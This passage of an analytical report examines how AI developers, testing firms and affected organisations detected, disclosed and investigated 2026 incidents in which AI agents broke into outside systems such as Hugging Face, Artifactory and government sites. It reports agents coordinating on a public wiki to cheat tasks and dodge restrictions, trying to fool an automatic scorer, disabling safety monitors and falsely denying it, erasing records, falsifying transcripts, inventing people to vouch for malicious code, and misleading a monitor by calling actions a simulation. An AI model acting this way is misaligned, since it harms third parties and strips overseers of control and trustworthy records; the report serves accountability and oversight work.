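OpenAI was already investigating its agents' other activity when two outsiders found a case it had not disclosed. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, chief executive of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They found that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers, using it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters published the findings on 4 September. According to The Next Web, the activity dated from May, and OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks.

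The wiki's moderators had been dealing with the agents since at least June, when they began deleting the pages. Fortune (2026) reports that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page. Nightingale found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers took this as evidence that employees had learned of the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI also stopped many of its agents that summer for other reasons.

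OpenAI said it had treated the wiki activity as misalignment and not as a security incident because it resembled misbehaviour already described in the company's research publications. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in went through its normal incident response because it had compromised the security of two companies. OpenAI acknowledged that this approach no longer worked, because misalignment had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact".

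The distinction makes sense inside an AI company, where security staff and alignment researchers do different jobs. But it made no difference to the people who ran the wiki, since somebody had to clean up the edits either way. OpenAI's own August protocol also requires staff to report unauthorised coordination between agents, which the agents on the wiki were doing.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced rules for publishing such cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misbehaviour by its models, and came with six reports from the previous six months. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, the framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. In one report, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking its user, in order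 to obtain a citation. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Chan that the process was a step in the right direction but remained "internal and voluntary".

The framework is about telling the public. OpenAI described its approach to private notices nine days later.

### Whom OpenAI notifies, and when

In its post of 25 September, as MeriTalk reports, OpenAI set out when it notifies an outside organisation:

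- a model may have bypassed security controls
- a model may have impaired the availability of an online service
- misaligned behaviour negatively affected a third party's website or service

The last criterion is broad enough to cover cases like the wiki. OpenAI's review had also found what it calls "agent spam", in which models post information on other people's sites that may need cleaning up. Its example was models using public wiki pages as shared message boards. OpenAI had not treated this activity as an incident in August, but by late September it was a reason to send a notice. The known extent of the problem would therefore have grown even if OpenAI had found no new activity.

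OpenAI's review covers roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 481 million transcripts because it measures the amount of data, not the number of files.

OpenAI expects the review to take months and is notifying organisations as it identifies cases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not moved as fast as it would like and was prioritising cases by severity (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*). This spares the worst-affected organisations from waiting for the whole review to end. But organisations with cases judged minor may hear only after their own logs have expired, when they can no longer check that judgment.

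In its 25 September post, OpenAI said that it had notified "dozens" of third parties. On 1 October, Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported a higher number. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) specifies that the figure of more than 100 covers notices sent by 26 September, one day after the post. OpenAI may have sent many notices that day, or "dozens" may have been a loose description of nearly 100. More than 100 appears to be the latest count OpenAI has given, and the true total is probably higher because the review was still under way.

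OpenAI generally withholds identifying details when needed to protect the affected parties, and lets them decide whether to go public. This is reasonable while a weakness remains open, but outsiders can't check that the notices went out, and people who use an affected service don't learn that their data may have been involved.

OpenAI has departed from the policy when governments were affected. Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI model had entered a government health statistics site, and OpenAI then acknowledged it. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 29 September the company had apologised and named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed in June. *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* (Zahn) includes the four among the organisations notified.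 OpenAI also confirmed that its models had used the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau. Owners of smaller sites have less power to get a public explanation.

### What a log search can miss

A developer can only search records that exist. After OpenAI staff split up a piece of software in November 2025, a missing setting caused the loss of some audit logs, which business customers use to check activity on their accounts. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have revealed the loss, so OpenAI learned of it from customers and opened an incident only on 19 February 2026. These were not training records, but the same kind of fault in training records could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that no incident had occurred.

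Agents can also interfere with the records. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* reports two cases from early October in which OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour while working on internal coding tasks. One suppressed all automatic security alerts. The other removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly claimed that it hadn't. Researchers also reported that month that rogue agents had erased records or made them inaccessible to hide hacking attempts. The security firm Asymmetric Security linked a swarm of agents to OpenAI and found that they had entered private test versions of live government websites.

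A search can also miss sessions because somebody else holds them or because the person designing the search did not think of them. The runs Anthropic missed in July were its own. Its count of four also leaves out the unauthorised actions Mythos 5 took in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic was still planning to examine those transcripts in September.

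The institute's case also shows how the definition of an incident can limit a search. In July, Anthropic began by looking for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. But the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so the model did harm without escaping. OpenAI has had the same problem, and acknowledged that models had used internet access "in unintended ways" or had lacked what it now considers the ideal restrictions. A developer that searches only for unauthorized internet access will miss an agent that misuses the access it was given. Anthropic's wider search would pick up more of these cases because it started from any sign of internet use. But Anthropic reported only whether it found anything as severe as the four known intrusions, so readers don't know how many less severe cases the search found.

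Since nobody can read millions of transcripts, AI models do most of the reading, and a transcript can mislead them. Anthropic tested whether its after-the-fact monitoring would have caught the intrusions. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The search of 481 million transcripts did find this intrusion again, so its reviewer was not misled in the same way. Running such a search twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it, would still be worthwhile.

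Outsiders can find some of what developers miss because they start from the traces that agents leave on public websites. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found data on the open web about OpenAI agents' visits to US government sites and passed it to OpenAI. According to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website, without success. The lab found other activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state government sites. It could not clearly attribute some of this to OpenAI, whose records could settle the question. Outsiders also cannot see an agent that enters a private database and posts nothing, as most of Anthropic's did. They are most likely to find message boards, spam and failed attacks on public sites.

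### Why a notice is not proof of harm

OpenAI says that a notice does not mean there was a security incident, and that it may instead point out a design issue or weakness the recipient might want to fix. Its criteria for notifying include cases in which a model may have bypassed a control, so some recipients will check their systems and find that nothing happened. The Department of Education reported no evidence that the failed hack Transluce found had affected its website or databases. In the SEC's case, OpenAI found that its models had read public information and found no sign that they had used credentials or changed anything. OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed was of this ordinary kind.

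OpenAI has an interest in having its notices read as warnings, because a hundred warnings sound much less alarming than a hundred break-ins. The explanation is still sensible, because a developer's records often don't show what happened inside the other system. Anthropic had this problem with its internal research model, where it was hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model had caused any harm. Only the recipient can check for deleted files, copied data or new accounts, so a developer that waited for proof of harm before sending a notice would often never send one.

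The counts are also a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI counts the organisations it has notified, many of them over minor activity, while Anthropic counts intrusions above a certain severity. A company that notifies organisations about minor activity will look worse than one that sets a high threshold or doesn't search at all. Each site counts equally in OpenAI's total, even though its agents did far more damage at Hugging Face than at most of the others.

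An agent may have done harm even if the organisation that receives a notice reports no problem. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, although in one of the three intrusions the model had deleted records. A recipient that sees nothing wrong should therefore search its logs before deciding that the warning was unnecessary.

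## What vendors and affected organisations say

Some of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026, and some of the suppliers whose products the agents used, have given their own accounts. These accounts include dates that the developers left out. But the organisations and suppliers had reputations to protect, and several still work with the developers, so they had reasons to be polite.

### Hugging Face's first announcement

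Hugging Face announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intruder.

Hugging Face dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The agents first obtained internal data early on Saturday 11 July and were gone by Monday afternoon. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, so staff were responding before it stopped. The detection lag was therefore at most about two and a half days, compared with more than eight at OpenAI. Hugging Face may still have taken part of the weekend to respond. Its list of improvements includes paging a responder within minutes of a serious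 alert "any day of the week", which suggests that this did not happen in July.

Hugging Face staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data, but it advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Braintrust had been similarly cautious in May.

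Hugging Face published before it knew who was responsible, and said so. It guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). In fact, OpenAI was testing its own models with their refusals reduced. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the case as apparently one of the first cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. The wrong guess did little harm, because Hugging Face had labelled it as a guess and its advice to users did not depend on who the attacker was. Publishing early also prompted OpenAI to make contact for the first time the next day, though it was then asking only about its own data.

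### A victim locked out of the best tools

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading commercial models, which Forlini reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The team finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually take days.

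Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it hosts open-weight models. However, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. A smaller victim might not have the computing power to follow Hugging Face's example.

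OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which, according to The Record, let Hugging Face use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and begun reconstructing it. A developer could instead offer such access to any organisation when notifying it, which is when the organisation has the most logs to read.

### The report to the police

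Hugging Face reported a crime by an unknown attacker, and four days after its announcement it learned that the attacker was OpenAI, a company it was willing to work with. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Reuters reported that the case had gone to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), but Forlini could not confirm this or find out when it happened, and the FBI declined to comment.

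Security specialist Bruce Schneier was less forgiving. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, he asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. Delangue's view of OpenAI's intentions is relevant to that question, but he is not the best judge because he is a victim who now cooperates with OpenAI.

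### What Hugging Face learned from OpenAI

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The company had unusually good evidence for a victim because, while stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside machine the agent had used as a base. They then matched these logs against Hugging Face's records. The summary that Schneier reprints does not explain how they got into that machine, which belonged to neither company.

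These logs helped Hugging Face answer the question it had left open on 16 July. The intruder had read operational records of searches and opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no other affected customer content. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, told Forlini that the agent had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This is consistent with the limited damage, but Hugging Face still needed two weeks after the intrusion ended to work out its scope.

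Hugging Face could not have learned everything from its own evidence. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agent controlled its operation entirely through public services, so the traffic did not lead directly to its owner. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, but it isn't clear whether they had recognised it before the two companies compared notes on 20 July. Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and it identified the operator and explained how its agents had reached the internet. Until then, Hugging Face had to allow for the possibility that the attacker was a criminal who might return.

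OpenAI also contributed to the timeline, and Hugging Face cites OpenAI's post for its account of the agents' escape. The timeline is therefore independent evidence of what happened inside Hugging Face, but not inside OpenAI. It also helps reconcile the companies' first accounts. OpenAI had emphasised stolen credentials, while Hugging Face had emphasised a malicious dataset. The agent had used one flaw in Hugging Face's handling of datasets to read credentials and another to run its own code.

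### Modal

The outside machine was running on Modal's cloud platform. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters on 28 July that a customer had published an unprotected connection that let anyone on the internet run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the agent had used this connection but had not compromised Modal's platform or the barriers between its customers.

Hugging Face then revised its report to make clear that the agent had not broken into Modal's infrastructure, a change Forlini noticed on 29 July. The distinction matters because Modal's other customers would have had to replace their credentials if the platform itself had been breached. A victim that publishes a detailed timeline can damage a supplier's reputation by describing the supplier's role loosely, so it is worth showing the supplier the relevant passage first.

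The customer who left the connection open remains unnamed. OpenAI promised on 28 July to keep notifying the owners of services its models had used, which in this case meant Modal. Modal knows which customer rents the machine, so it could pass the warning on. The agents had been running code there since 9 July, but neither company has given a date for OpenAI's notice to Modal or for any warning from Modal to the customer.

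### JFrog and the flaws in Artifactory

OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July, two days after the agents had overloaded the program. JFrog wrote in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (27 July 2026) that OpenAI had reported the flaws "responsibly and immediately" and that JFrog had released fixes for all customers. JFrog's cloud customers were already protected, but those who run Artifactory on their own machines, as OpenAI did, had to install an update.

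"Immediately" is accurate if counted from 5 July, when OpenAI's security responders found the compromised administrator account. But agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since 26 May, and responders knew on 27 June that agents were using it as a route to other machines. An investigation in June might have found the flaw earlier and given JFrog more time to fix it.

In an update on 5 August, JFrog added that OpenAI had a fully patched system within two days of the "first security event". This seems to mean the outage of 4 July, which fits OpenAI's decision to resume tests on 7 July. However, Willison's timeline of OpenAI's conference talk shows that the agents broke into Artifactory again between 8 and 19 July through another unknown flaw, so the system had been fully patched only against known flaws. JFrog sells Artifactory and was arguing that fast repairs are the new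 basis for trust, so it had little reason to dwell on the second break-in.

Other customers probably waited longer than OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI was still working with its unnamed vendor on a patch. Several entries for Artifactory appeared in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws on 27 July, according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. That was 21 days after OpenAI's first report. On 31 July the Dutch government's cyber security centre (NCSC) published *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), a notice of the fixes that also cites OpenAI's account. JFrog may have shipped some of the fixes before it listed them.

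It is still unclear how many flaws the agents used. OpenAI wrote of a single unknown flaw, while JFrog wrote of several. it-daily found at least three catalogue entries that credit OpenAI researchers, and Willison (2026) counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes. OpenAI's update of 28 July explains part of the difference, because the company had also reported other flaws that its models found during its review. But neither company had confirmed which catalogued flaws the agents had exploited, so customers did not know which attacks to look for in their own logs. JFrog (2026) published another entry on 12 August, about the integrity of stored packages, but it is unclear whether the agents had used that flaw.

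OpenAI and JFrog otherwise followed the usual order of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI did not name the product until 28 July, a week after its 21 July statement and after JFrog had announced the fixes. The delay kept other attackers from learning where to look, but it also left companies running their own copies of Artifactory unaware that AI agents had already found a way through it. A private warning could have reduced their risk, for instance by advising them to restrict Artifactory's internet access until an update was ready. JFrog has not said when it first contacted these companies.

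### Irregular and its four clients

In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during hacking tests that Irregular ran. A spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's case involved the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

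Anthropic attributes the open internet connection on the test machines to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which implies both sides had a part in it. OpenAI (2026) calls it a misconfiguration of the testing environment, which puts more of the responsibility on Irregular, since the firm ran the machines and was best placed to check the connection. But the developers had supplied models with reduced safeguards, and any of them could have asked for proof of isolation before a test began, as Anthropic now does.

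Constantin sees the case as a failure to manage one supplier rather than as four developers each losing control of a model. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why one of Anthropic's models stopped when it recognised that its target was real while another went on to delete records.

Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, and OpenAI says it was notified on 29 July. Anthropic found its cases in its own records and was the first to give notice, informing Irregular on 27 July. The dates suggest that Anthropic's message led Irregular to check its other clients' tests. If so, the discovery of all four developers' cases goes back to OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face on 21 July, shortly before Anthropic began its search.

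Warning a victim requires knowing which organisation the model entered and what it did there. Anthropic had its models' transcripts and contacted the organisations itself. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation, which found that a fictional target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI's model broke into the site, then found and used credentials for running it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had also attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. If both developers used the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same company, but neither developer has named its victim.

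OpenAI writes that "affected third parties were notified" but does not say who notified them or when. When a developer and a testing firm each have part of the information, each may assume that the other has notified the affected parties. A contract could settle this by naming the responsible party and setting a deadline. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to set clearer processes for notification and escalation with its outside testers, so the existing ones were presumably not clear enough.

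Martin asked Irregular in early August whether the publicly known companies were the only ones affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and they could not "go into further details", but there were "no current open issues". They declined to explain whether "issues" meant faulty test environments or undisclosed break-ins. If Irregular told Google in late July, as its September statement implies, it already knew of a fourth affected developer when Martin asked.

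Testing firms see their clients' unreleased models and normally owe them confidentiality, so Irregular may have felt that Google had to make its own announcement, though Irregular did not give that reason. Its silence need not have hurt the three companies that Google's model entered, if someone had told them privately, but it kept the public from learning how far the fault extended. The spokesperson's emphasis that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action" informed people but also protected the firm. Martin notes that this claim is hard to square with Anthropic's description of a model going to "extensive lengths" in one attack.

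Anthropic went public on 30 July, a week after its first finding, and later said it had wanted to disclose quickly. OpenAI followed on 4 August, six days after Irregular's notice and one day after the UK's AI Security Institute told it about a separate incident. OpenAI covered both cases in one post and presented them as a reason for the industry to improve its testing standards, but did not explain why it took six days to publish. Meta confirmed its case the same week. Google's case became public through Bloomberg on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and its reasons for waiting are not clear. Google may have notified the three companies privately in July, which would have protected them just as well as a public announcement, but outsiders cannot tell without the dates of those notices.

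### The UK institute's report on itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a much fuller account of its failed test than Irregular gave of its own. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in AISI's hacking exercise took unauthorised actions on the open internet, which AISI had deliberately given them access to. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code.

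According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a security monitor flagged data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour, they had found the malicious proposal, declared an incident and stopped the related tests. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. The activity had gone undetected for at most about three days. Staff then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

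AISI was partly lucky that the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this looked strange because the agents already had legitimate internet access. An agent that used the ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact and that a monitor built for the test could have reacted sooner. People outside AISI also helped prevent harm without knowing they were dealing with a government test. A project maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment.

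Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports. GitHub was the right intermediary because it can reach people whom AISI might know only by username. The clean-up also mattered because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found and reused an access token that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had left in public.

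AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the incident and one day before publishing. The delay gave AISI time to check every run, but it could have sent a provisional notice much earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI was still investigating on 28 July, so OpenAI would have had good reason to want to know that the model had overstepped its limits in a test elsewhere.

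AISI openly admits its own mistakes in the report. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, and nobody had told it how it could use the internet. AISI had also judged the risk of open access from earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. A public body can admit mistakes more easily because it has no customers to lose. AISI also describes the episode as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, which is generous given that it had not anticipated the incident and that real people were targeted.

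### The dates side by side

In the rows for Irregular's clients, "notice" means a message to the organisation that the model entered. Constantin dates the tests to May, although the earliest case Anthropic found in its July search was in April. The table leaves out the January case that Anthropic found later.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 13 July; OpenAI: 19 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face: 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
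| Artifactory flaws | From 26 May | Agents seen online about 26 May; compromised account found 5 July | OpenAI to JFrog: 6 July; later reports undated | JFrog: 27 July |
| Modal customer's machine | From 9 July | Unknown | Unknown | 28 July |
| Anthropic's models, Irregular's tests | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's model, Irregular's test | May | By 29 July | By 4 August, sender not stated | 4 August |
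| Meta's model, Irregular's test | May | By late July | Unknown | Early August |
| Google's model, Irregular's tests | May | By late July | Unknown | 18 September |
| AISI's agents | 25–28 July | 28 July | OpenAI: 3 August; GitHub: before 4 August | 4 August |

Hugging Face and AISI were monitoring their systems as the agents acted, and each detected the problem within three days. The break-ins during Irregular's tests lasted only as long as the test runs, but nobody noticed them for about two months or more. Anthropic then contacted the victims within a few days. Live monitoring of those tests could have let the victims know months earlier, while faster notification would have saved days at most.

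## Reviews by outside investigators

Outside investigators can check what developers and suppliers write about themselves, but only as far as the terms of their engagement allow. In 2026, the developer usually chose the investigators, agreed the questions with them and kept some control over what they published. No outsider appears to have published a review of how a developer detected, handled and reported an intrusion by its own agents.

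### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

On 29 July, eight days after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed terms with two non-profits for an investigation. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Greenblatt had recently published his own list of 13 points to investigate, so OpenAI had accepted a reviewer who still had questions about its account.

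Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment, but that OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had requested one of these, about whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. METR had earlier published a longer list of topics such an investigation could cover. The agreement left out three of them, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

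The period reviewed was also shorter in practice than the formal one of 26 June to 13 July. Virtually all the data came from 7 July or later, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The alert of 27 June and the repairs of 5 July fell within the formal period, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the repairs and had no mandate to ask how staff had responded. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps in between. The agents' use of the German-language wiki dated from May, before the formal period began.

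### How the investigators checked the evidence

A company that selects the evidence for an outside review can leave things out, even by accident. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits deepened their understanding and led them to revise and expand the report.

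To test whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. This check could not reveal activity that left no trace on the board or that took place before 7 July. Outsiders can use the same method wherever a company holds two sets of records that should match.

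The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

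OpenAI collected its copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but cannot rule it out. The slow detection therefore made the evidence less certain, as well as allowing harm at Hugging Face.

### What the review adds on detection and response

The response was outside the scope of their investigation, but Wijk and colleagues found support in the transcripts for Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. This is independent evidence that Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators could not find out why, though the agents were running on OpenAI's machines.

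OpenAI told the investigators that agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, nine days before responders found the unauthorised account. The investigators did not check that date. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Those conversations took place in August, so they do not establish what the researchers knew at the time.

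Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most earlier accounts, including OpenAI's, had described the attack as a search for the test's answers.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions, and they report that none did except where noted. OpenAI let them publish thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. Nothing suggests that these changes altered a finding, but readers can't compare the drafts, and reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason to avoid a quarrel. The investigators' report and OpenAI's own came out on the same day, but neither confirms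 the other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

### CrowdStrike and legal privilege

CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings for OpenAI's outside lawyers, but it does not appear to have published what it examined or whether it disagreed with any of the findings.

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice, and it can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the facts. The work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If either applies, the company can generally refuse to give the expert's report to the people suing it. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a court can still order the company to produce its logs, but a victim without the expert's analysis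 has to pay someone else to repeat it.

Hiring the expert through a law firm does not guarantee secrecy. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a report by the security firm Mandiant to plaintiffs suing over a breach. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

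That ruling gave other companies a reason to put less in writing and share findings with fewer people. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing and restricted who inside the company could read the findings. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI's lawyers did this. If they did, it would work against the main lesson of OpenAI's report, which was that warnings had not reached the people in charge.

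A company that publishes part of a privileged analysis can also lose privilege over the rest, so its lawyers have reason to advise against publishing even favourable findings. It can avoid this by commissioning one report for its lawyers and another, from different investigators, for everyone else. OpenAI did something similar, but the investigators who wrote the public report had no authority to examine the response.

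### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate intrusions by Anthropic's models. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic allowed METR to read transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed its own employees to share confidential information with METR.

Each of these terms removes a limit that applied at OpenAI. Eight weeks gives METR time to ask for more data if the first set is incomplete. Transcripts from other periods let it look for a pattern. With the permission for staff, employees will probably say more than they would if they had to guess what is confidential. The engagement had already led Anthropic's own staff to discover the January intrusion.

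METR does not appear to have published its findings on the intrusions by late November. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended on 4 November, so the parties may have extended the work, or METR may still have been writing. METR published two other assessments of Anthropic that autumn, on other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on an internal Anthropic document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express confirms in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

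Still, the second assessment shows how Anthropic handles redactions. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

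That defence is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for incident response. A rival gains little from learning when Anthropic detected an intrusion, who decided to continue a test or when someone phoned the victim. There is more reason to withhold details of monitoring, because an intruder or a later model might use them to avoid detection. An investigator could leave those out and still publish a complete timeline.

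Anthropic's terms became more generous in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content. It is not clear whether these terms also govern the earlier investigation of the intrusions.

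Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal after a breach, because if a company runs its internal inquiry through its lawyers, even the outsiders with the widest access may not see the result.

Developers have reason to be cautious about letting outsiders hold sensitive records. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near-misses. OpenAI usually handled this risk by keeping the evidence on its own premises, which protects its secrets without restricting what reviewers may conclude.

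### OpenAI's November pilot

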